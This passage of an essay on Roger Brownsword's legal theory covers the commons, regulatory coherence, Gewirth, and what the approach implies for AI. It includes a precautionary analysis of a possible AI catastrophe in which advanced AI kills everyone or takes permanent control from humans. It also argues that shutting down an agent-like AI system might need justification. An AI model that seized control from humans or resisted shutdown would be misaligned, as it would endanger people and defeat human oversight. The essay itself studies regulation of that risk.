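That check tests regulatory coherence. Rules can fail to fit with one another, with a regime's stated values, or with the commons. English contract law has a well-known mismatch between rules. A creditor who promises to accept part of a debt as full payment can usually still demand the rest, but a builder who promises a subcontractor extra money for work already owed may have to pay it.

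Brownsword's main example is *Brüstle v Greenpeace*. Oliver Brüstle, a German neuroscientist, held a patent on cells made from human embryonic stem cells, which he hoped would help treat diseases such as Parkinson's. Greenpeace challenged the patent. A 1998 EU directive prohibits patents on uses of human embryos "for industrial or commercial purposes", and in 2011 the Court of Justice ruled that the ban covered inventions whose production required destroying embryos.

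Under the ruling, the law permits the research but denies patents on its results. The legal scholar Aurora Plomer objects that a legal system cannot consistently permit something while refusing property rights over it on the ground that it violates human dignity. Brownsword replies that this confuses two activities, since regulators might welcome research into a life-saving test but think it wrong for anyone to exploit the test commercially. He adds that regulators can permit an activity without encouraging it, as he suspects liberal-minded parents often do with teenagers.

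This reply shows that permitting research and refusing patents can be consistent, but it works less well for Brüstle's cells, because the complaint there was partly about the destruction of embryos, which happens in the laboratory whether or not anyone obtains a patent. A better defence is that different authorities made the two rules. Member states disagree about whether to allow the research and each decides for itself, while the directive sets a common rule for patents. Letting communities differ means accepting some inconsistency. The drawback is fairly small in this case, because a country that approves of the research can still allow it.

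The other objection is that the ruling does not fit Europe's declared commitment to human rights, since the European Court of Human Rights has not given embryos such strong protection. Brownsword thinks this can be answered too, because a court can decline to give embryos a right to life without forbidding governments to protect them. He also refers to his work with Beyleveld on precaution, which could support protecting a being whose moral status nobody can establish.

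He thinks the critics should have objected to the directive instead. It allows patents on material isolated from the human body, including gene sequences, to support a European biotechnology market, but it also excludes some inventions on grounds of morality and dignity. Judges who apply such a law faithfully will reproduce its tensions. In 2012 the German Federal Court of Justice reduced the ruling's practical effect by upholding an amended version of Brüstle's patent. It held that stem cells alone are not embryos because they cannot develop into a human being.

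Coherence with the commons is Brownsword's own addition, and he wants regulators to check it first. In *Law School 2061*, a review of two of Brownsword's books, Lucy explains that Brownsword extends coherence to all three tiers and to technical controls as well as legal rules. Checking for coherence with the commons does not decide Brüstle's case. A permissive patent law and a restrictive one would both pass, because neither granting nor refusing a patent on nerve cells threatens human existence or agency.

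### Communities that disagree internally

The argument so far has treated each community as having one set of values, but *Between Rocks and Hard Places* (Brownsword, 2022) considers communities whose members hold different values. Its main example is Heidi Crowter, a campaigner with Down's syndrome who challenged Britain's abortion law because it has different rules for pregnancies in which the child is likely to be seriously disabled. The High Court rejected her claim in 2021. Brownsword thinks appeals to human rights were unlikely to help her, because the courts do not treat a fetus as having rights and human rights law generally favours individual choice.

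Brownsword discusses several ways to reduce such conflicts, none of which removes them. Governments can consult widely, but people who care about the outcome will still object if they lose. Judges can say that they apply law, not morals, but then they may seem out of touch. Legislators can let smaller communities decide. He interprets the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Dobbs*, which returned abortion law to the states, as an example of this strategy. Similarly, counties in Wales once made their own rules about opening pubs on Sundays.

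Local decisions may suit local majorities but leave minorities worse off. When Brownsword suggested local decision-making, Peruzzo and colleagues objected that women in some patriarchal regions of Brazil cannot even decide freely whether to have sex, and that local control would give more power to the people who already dominate them. Brownsword agreed that this was important, and that a federal government might need to keep such decisions to counter regressive views.

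His theory supports a stronger answer, because a woman who cannot refuse sex lacks physical security and control over her own life, which belong to the commons. No community has the authority to take them away, so the objection applies whether or not the country is federal. Whether abortion belongs in the same category is a harder question. Brownsword treats it as a matter on which communities may differ, but someone who thinks that a forced pregnancy deprives a woman of agency will disagree.

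He applies the commons test to Crowter's case and finds that the law neither threatens human survival nor makes community life impossible. But he adds that failing to make enough room for conscientious objection "might be an issue at this level". In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Glasgow midwives could refuse to take part in abortions but could not refuse to supervise staff who did. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Sweden could require midwives to perform all the duties of the job.

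If conscience belongs to the commons and access to abortion does not, Brownsword's ordering would always put the midwife's refusal first, even in a town where every midwife refused. He could avoid this by treating abortion as health care, which he already places in the commons, but that would create another horizontal conflict that the ordering does not settle.

### Whether agency is neutral ground

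Brownsword describes the commons as "strictly neutral" between rival ethics. Utilitarians, dignitarians and defenders of rights must all be alive, and able to form and pursue purposes, before they can argue with one another. In his 2019 article, he says he means agency in a thin sense, like the one criminal law presupposes when it holds people responsible for their actions. An entrepreneur and a monk who has vowed obedience are both agents in this sense.

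But his list of what agents need is more demanding. They must be free to choose their own ends and form their own identities, and he says that no other view of human potential is plausible in the twenty-first century. A religious community might choose its members' work and spouses and teach them that wanting to invent oneself is a form of pride. Its members could still be safe and well fed, trust one another, and pursue purposes together. This community would do no harm to the commons on the thin account, but it would on the fuller one, and Brownsword would then be condemning it for much the same reasons as any liberal.

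Brownsword could reply that people who have never had a chance to question their community's values do not really hold them. This would justify a right to ask questions and to leave, which seems a reasonable minimum. It is more than some communities allow but much less than a liberal society offers. However, his more ambitious claims, such as that privacy may be essential to becoming oneself, need the fuller account, and the commons becomes less neutral as it protects more.

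The requirement to protect moral agency has the same problem. Some utilitarians would be satisfied with Vallor's well-behaved Athenians, as long as everyone was better off. Brownsword accepts that identifying the conditions will not be "a mechanical process" and that some of them will be controversial.

### Whether the theory needs Gewirth

Needing the commons doesn't by itself give people a duty to preserve it for others. Citizens of a rich country have a selfish reason to protect their own food supply and coastline, but not necessarily to stop their emissions from making other places uninhabitable. Brownsword deals with this by considering agents "who reason impartially" and therefore accept that every human has a stake in the commons. But a selfish citizen could ask why anyone should reason impartially.

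The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to answer that question in *Reason and Morality* (1978), and Beyleveld and Brownsword defend his theory. In outline, Gewirth argues from the point of view of anyone who acts:

1. I act for purposes that I consider worth achieving.
2. I cannot achieve any purpose without some freedom and well-being.
3. I must therefore claim a right to freedom and well-being.
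4. My ground for this claim is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
5. Every other agent has the same ground, so I must accept that they have the same right.

If the argument succeeds, citizens who destroy other people's living conditions contradict themselves. Critics mostly dispute the step from needing something to claiming a right to it. I may need water and fight anyone who tries to take mine without believing they have a duty to leave it alone.

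Relying on Gewirth would also make the commons less neutral, because his conclusion is a theory of individual rights, which is one of the three rival ethics. In *Regulatory Coherence*, Brownsword uses Gewirth to support a liberal interpretation based on rights. A dignitarian could fairly object to a supposedly neutral commons with the same foundation.

Brownsword can probably do without the proof. Utilitarians count everyone's welfare, defenders of human rights recognise everyone's rights, and dignitarians value every human life. All of them have reasons to think it wrong to make the planet uninhabitable for others, so they can support the commons without agreeing on why. He would still need something like Gewirth's theory to argue against people who think foreigners do not matter.

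### Who decides and who enforces

Brownsword writes that, ideally, special institutions would look after the commons, and ordinary courts would refer questions about it to them. No such institutions exist. Until they do, he thinks that anyone should be able to raise a question about the commons before any governing body, and that every court has a "residual jurisdiction" to deal with it.

He applies this to a 2024 case in which an association of older Swiss women complained about their government's response to climate change. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated their right to respect for private and family life. One judge dissented, saying the majority had created a new right. Brownsword prefers the majority's decision, given how poorly other institutions protect the climate, but not its reasoning. He thinks the court should have said openly that it was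 protecting a condition that all human rights depend on, instead of presenting climate protection as part of privacy.

His approach would be more candid, but it would let judges decide which matters a democratic majority may not decide. Courts in different countries might also disagree about conditions that are supposed to be the same everywhere. This is a reason to keep the list of conditions short. The political writer Mark Leonard, whom Brownsword cites with approval, compares world order to a Russian doll, with very few rules in the outer layer to prevent war or climate change from destroying the planet. Judges could apply a list like that with less risk of imposing their own politics.

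Enforcement is a bigger problem. Brownsword told Peruzzo and colleagues that the world is doing "very, very badly" at protecting the commons, and he called this a fundamental failure of governance. He has proposed an international observatory to monitor new technologies, but sees little prospect of one at present. He said any such scheme would be "full of holes" without countries such as the United States, China and Russia.

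This failure is consistent with his claim that the duty exists, since people can have duties they ignore, but it shows that actual agreements matter more than the thought experiment suggests. Each settler can accept restraint because they know the others have promised to do the same. A country that cuts its emissions alone takes on the burden and may still fail to protect the climate. States therefore often need a treaty before they will act on the duty, even though they may have the duty without one.

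Some measures require less cooperation. Lucy ends his review with a playful report from the year 2061, in which some countries delay every new law while officials check its effect on the commons and the rule of law. In those countries, companies and public bodies must also disclose technological controls in advance so that an independent commission can examine them. A government could introduce such checks without waiting for the great powers, although they would not protect the country from threats that begin abroad.

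## What the approach implies for AI

Brownsword wants regulators to put AI through the same ordered checks as any other technology. In *Regulating Automated Healthcare and Research Technologies*, he discusses ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The group wanted AI to be "human-centric" and proposed four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It recommended reasoned deliberation for conflicts between these principles, but ruled out trading off some rights, such as human dignity.

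Brownsword agrees, but he places the commons above even those rights. In his view, AI that exposes no individual to an unacceptable risk may still not be fully human-centric. He thinks regulators must first ask whether it threatens the conditions for human existence, self-development or moral agency.

### AI and the three parts of the commons

Brownsword describes the fear that people who want more safety and comfort will rely on ever more intelligent machines, until humans die out or survive in a much diminished state. This threat has little to do with medicine in particular, since a program that reads X-rays does not endanger human survival. If the fear is well-founded, he says, communities must be "extremely careful about how far and how fast they go". This advice is much milder than the zero-risk policy he recommends a few sentences later.

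In *AI and Fundamental Rights* (2023), Brownsword connects catastrophe with damage to the conditions for agency as well as existence. By that standard, AI could be catastrophic without killing anyone, for example if constant monitoring left people unable to form their own purposes.

Self-development is at stake because developers of medical AI want data from patients, research volunteers and the general public. If privacy belongs to the commons, as it does on one of Brownsword's readings, a hospital could not justify removing private spaces just by getting patients' consent. This argument is stronger against a device that listens to an elderly patient at home all day than against a collection of anonymous X-rays, which hardly removes a private space and may help to train a program that finds tumours doctors miss.

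Machines threaten moral agency when they take over decisions people ought to make themselves. Brownsword worries that automation could relieve doctors and researchers of their moral responsibilities, even when its designers mean well. Suppose a program selects which patient gets the last intensive-care bed, and the staff simply carry out its decision. The choice might be a good one, but the staff would no longer be working out what was right and acting on their own judgement.

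Patients may also object to machines. Brownsword discusses Ernest Quintana, a patient in a Californian hospital who was told by a doctor on a robot's screen that the medical team could do no more and that he would soon die. His family were shocked. Brownsword asks whether they were expressing a preference for the human touch, defending a value that defines their community, or raising a concern about the commons. He leaves the question open, although regulators must answer it to know whether they may balance the family's interest against others.

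The Quintana case looks more like a question of preference or community values than of the commons. A human doctor spoke to Quintana through a robot that showed the doctor's image. The hospital may have been unkind, but it did not hand a moral decision to a machine. An AI system that decided to end treatment and then told the patient would come much closer to Brownsword's concern.

### Rule by people or by machines

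Regulators can also use AI themselves. In *Law, Technology, and Our Governance Dilemma*, Brownsword (2024) argues that people are dissatisfied with law largely because humans run it, yet they don't want to lose the human element. His example is a fictional golf club whose members damage the greens with their carts. The club forbids this and fines offenders, but some members treat the fine as a fee. It then installs cameras, which members resent and easily avoid. Finally, it modifies the carts so they stop before reaching a green. This protects the greens, but members no longer decide whether to respect one another's interests.

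Brownsword told Peruzzo and colleagues that he finds the phrase "human-centric AI" puzzling, since people generally use AI to take humans out of the process. He sees both losses and gains in this. An algorithm might refuse someone bail without giving a reason the person could understand, but eBay's automated system settles millions of small disputes a year, many between people who could never afford to go to court.

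A version of the bail problem has already come up in American sentencing. In *State v Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin court sentenced a man after seeing a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit further crimes. The state's Supreme Court held that judges may consider such a score but may not rely on it. Brownsword wonders whether judges can do one without the other in practice. He also asks whether people would accept an automated decision if another AI system wrote a judgment to go with it. This is a practical question, because language models can now write convincing judgments. A defendant could fairly object if the stated reasons had nothing to do with how the decision was made, because they would then have to appeal against reasons that had not affected it.

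Brownsword thinks people are also changing what they mean by trust. He told Peruzzo and colleagues that trusting a person means judging, without a guarantee, that they will do the right thing. When his friends say they would not trust a driverless car, they mean only that it might crash. Engineers could make AI extremely reliable without making it trustworthy in the moral sense.

Brownsword would let each community choose between human and automated government. When he put a similar choice to people he knew, most had a firm preference but they divided about equally, and he could not decide himself. But his own theory limits the choice. If moral agency belongs to the commons, no community may automate so much that its members stop making moral decisions. Automatic gates at an airport are well within this limit, because passengers still make plenty of other choices. A city that made every kind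 of wrongdoing physically impossible might well exceed it.

Brownsword (2025), in *Law's Imperfect Governance*, warns that losing respect for law may lead to disorder and even threats to human existence, while replacing law with technology may diminish human agency. AI could therefore help a government protect one part of the commons while damaging another.

### Whether an AI system could be an agent

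So far AI has appeared only as a tool or a danger, but in their 2012 paper Beyleveld and Brownsword expect robotics and AI to make questions about moral status harder. Their argument begins with someone who accepts a duty to treat every agent as an end and never merely as a means. They define an agent as a self-conscious being that acts for ends it feels it has chosen.

This person can be certain only that they themselves are an agent. Anyone else might be "a mindless automaton programmed to behave like an agent", and no experiment could rule this out. The person would break their most basic duty by treating a real agent as an object, but would wrong nobody by treating an automaton as an agent. They must therefore treat anything that behaves like an agent as one.

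Beyleveld and Brownsword answer the objection that the argument would also protect rocks and tables, which might have hidden minds too, by saying that people can have a duty only to do what is possible and meaningful. An agent's rights are rights to act and to pursue purposes, and nobody can respect a table's choices because it never makes any. Animals that behave partly like agents should receive protection in proportion to how closely they approach agency.

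Søren Holm and John Coggon, who also questioned the idea of stewardship, disputed the argument, and Beyleveld and Shaun Pattinson published a reply in 2010. The 2012 paper itself shows one weakness: the argument works only for people who already accept an absolute duty towards all agents. Beyleveld and Brownsword concede that it would not be unreasonable for anyone else to refuse to treat apparent agents as agents. They think Gewirth's theory can establish the duty, so the argument depends on that theory being sound.

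Whether current AI systems meet the condition depends on what counts as behaving like an agent. Fluent conversation doesn't seem to be enough, because a system can describe purposes without pursuing any. Systems that plan a long task, choose methods and correct their own mistakes are harder to judge. Their users usually set the goal, but employers set goals for human workers too. Perhaps the best reason for doubt is that most of these systems pursue nothing until somebody gives them a task, though engineers could change that fairly easily.

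Sceptics usually answer that an AI system only imitates the human writing it was trained on. This is a sensible point about evidence, because such a system would probably talk like an agent whether or not it was one. But Beyleveld and Brownsword cannot easily make this argument, because they hold that we must treat other humans as agents even though those humans might be programmed automata. To exclude AI, they would have to show that knowing how a machine works removes some of the doubt about whether it is an agent. That would require an account of which mechanisms can produce a mind, and they think no evidence can settle whether an apparent agent is a real one.

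Treating AI systems as agents could also seriously harm others. Beyleveld and Brownsword consider cases in which recognising one being as an agent would harm another. They say regulators must first treat the doubtful being as an agent, regardless of that harm, and then compare its interests with everyone else's. If the interests are equal, they suggest, regulators might favour the being that plainly behaves like an agent over the doubtful one. This would not favour humans over an AI system that behaved just as plainly like an agent. A company that wanted to shut such a system down would need a justification, though preventing serious harm to people would surely be one.

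The argument also fits badly with Brownsword's later work. In *Regulating Automated Healthcare and Research Technologies*, he says each community must decide for itself whether robots have moral status or legal personality. But under the 2012 argument, if an AI system behaves like an agent, everyone who accepts the basic duty must treat it as one, whatever their community prefers. Brownsword's definition of the commons would also need revision, because it is based on what humans need, and other agents might need different things.

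### Legal personality

Communities can differ more easily over legal personality than over moral status. A company can own property and be sued, although nobody thinks it has a mind. Lawmakers could give an AI system similar powers for convenience, or refuse them to a system that deserved moral protection. Brownsword asks, in the title of a 2025 chapter listed in *Professor Roger Brownsword*, whether treating AI as a legal person is "simply a means to a regulatory end".

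The European Parliament had such a purpose in mind in 2017, when it suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Hundreds of experts in AI and robotics signed an open letter against the idea, according to *Tool or Colleague?*. *AI as Legal Persons* (Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, 2024) finds that current rules, particularly in the EU, generally resist legal personhood for AI, and that courts are unlikely to grant it without legislation. Utah went further in March 2024 and passed a statute denying AI legal personhood, according to Middle Templar's *can a machine be a person*.

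Beyleveld and Brownsword discuss a comparable question about children. English law holds ten-year-olds criminally responsible, and most of them behave like agents, but neuroscientists broadly agree that the parts of the brain that restrain impulses are still undeveloped at that age. Regulators who fear blaming a child unfairly might therefore treat ten-year-olds as agents with rights but not as fully responsible ones. Separating rights from responsibility would also be useful for AI. If lawmakers made an AI system responsible for the damage it caused, its manufacturer might escape paying, and the victim would have a claim against something with no money. Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping the manufacturer liable, even if they decided that the system deserved some protection.

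### Applying precaution to advanced AI

Beyleveld and Brownsword's 2012 test cases did not include a catastrophe caused by AI. This section applies their rules to one, but the figures and conclusions are not theirs. Some researchers think there is a substantial chance that advanced AI will kill everyone or permanently take control from humans. Others think the chance is negligible. Suppose that credible estimates run from 0.1% to 20%.

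The PRPR in its basic form applies only under extreme uncertainty. Disagreement among experts is not extreme uncertainty, because even a wide range of estimates narrows the possibilities. But nobody can calculate this probability from past cases, as an insurer can with house fires, so the estimates are only as good as the reasons behind them. If regulators found that the estimates were little more than expressions of optimism or alarm, they could reasonably conclude that the uncertainty was extreme. They would then compare the error of proceeding with the error of stopping, and choose to stop, because losing humanity is worse than losing the benefits of a technology.

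If they accept the estimates, they can use the method for probability ranges. Suppose that success with advanced AI would be worth 100 units and has a probability of 50–90%. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units. The expected values are:

- expected benefit: 50–90 units
- expected cost: 10–2,000 units

Regulators should refuse, because a mistaken optimist stands to lose 2,000 units and a mistaken pessimist gives up 90. Minimax regret also supports refusing, since the maximum regret is 1,950 for proceeding and 80 for refusing. Under Beyleveld and Brownsword's method, regulators would proceed only if experts could show that the probability of catastrophe was below 0.9%.

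Even that limit looks too high. Most people would not accept a one-in-200 chance of extinction for any technology, however useful, which suggests that a catastrophe is far more than 100 times as bad as success would be good. If it were a million times as bad, perhaps because it would also prevent all future generations from existing, the limit would fall below one in a million.

Under Brownsword's zero-risk policy, regulators would have to stop regardless of the benefit if the concern was well-founded. At the illustrative estimates, regulators should therefore stop under all three rules. The rules would give different results only if research greatly lowered the highest credible estimate.

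That gives the highest estimate great weight, but a single alarmed expert should not be able to set policy for everyone. Regulators could ask each expert to explain how the catastrophe would happen and what evidence would change their mind, then disregard estimates with no argument behind them. They should apply the same test to very low estimates, particularly those from companies that want to build the technology.

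Because research might reduce the doubt, the rules support a moratorium rather than a permanent ban. The moratorium need not cover programs that read X-rays or route ambulances, so society could keep many of the medical benefits. But researchers may be unable to test whether they can control a very powerful system until somebody has built one. The moratorium would therefore need to allow work on gradually more capable systems under strict conditions, or researchers might never gather the evidence needed to end it.

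The calculation also assumes that regulators who refuse will remove the danger. One country cannot do this if companies elsewhere continue. If its moratorium would reduce the highest estimate only from 20% to 19.5%, the country would avert at most 50 units of expected harm while giving up as much as 90 units of benefit, so under the range method it should proceed. An international agreement that removed most of the danger would easily justify giving up that benefit.

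Even an agreement might not bind everyone. Brownsword worries about "outlaws" who see themselves as having no stake in civilised life getting hold of powerful tools. Advanced AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic. The PRPR would then be hard to apply for the familiar reason that both allowing and restricting the technology could be dangerous. Regulators would need to ask whether less powerful AI could provide the same protection.

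### Which tier current policies rely on

Brownsword and Dimatteo (2025), in *The Cambridge Handbook of the Governance of Technology*, observe that companies and governments agree on the need to regulate AI but not on what a workable framework would look like. Beyleveld and Brownsword (2025), in *AI and governance*, describe the EU's AI Act as relatively precautionary, with rules that depend on the level of risk. Britain prefers flexible principles without the force of law and calls its approach "pro-innovation".

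Both mostly belong to the bottom tier, where regulators look for an acceptable balance. Brownsword describes the AI Act as a set of conditions for the "socially acceptable" use of AI, though fundamental rights limit what the EU may accept. His theory therefore allows the EU and the UK to differ, as long as neither endangers the commons.

Brownsword is more critical of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which requires AI systems to be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In his scheme these are community values, and he thinks the drafters missed a chance to name the conditions on which all such values depend. Someone who feared that AI threatened human existence might have to frame the claim as a privacy complaint, as the Swiss women did with climate change. Brownsword would give people a direct remedy. A court would still have to judge whether the danger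 was real, but he cites the legal scholar Eric Johnson, who argued that judges should not refuse to hear a claim that the collider could destroy the world merely because the physics was difficult.

People who want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, usually appeal to human survival, which is in Brownsword's top tier. His ordering can't establish whether their fear is well-founded, but if it is, survival takes priority over any jobs or profits lost to a ban.

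Opponents of strict AI regulation in the United States often argue that it would let China overtake American companies. If the concern is about markets or prestige, it belongs to the bottom tier and cannot outweigh a threat to human existence. But some fear that a rival with better AI could attack or dominate other countries. Brownsword counts peaceful coexistence among the foundational conditions, so this concern also belongs to the top tier. Regulators would then have to weigh the danger of falling behind against the danger of racing to develop AI. An agreement that both countries could verify would reduce both dangers.
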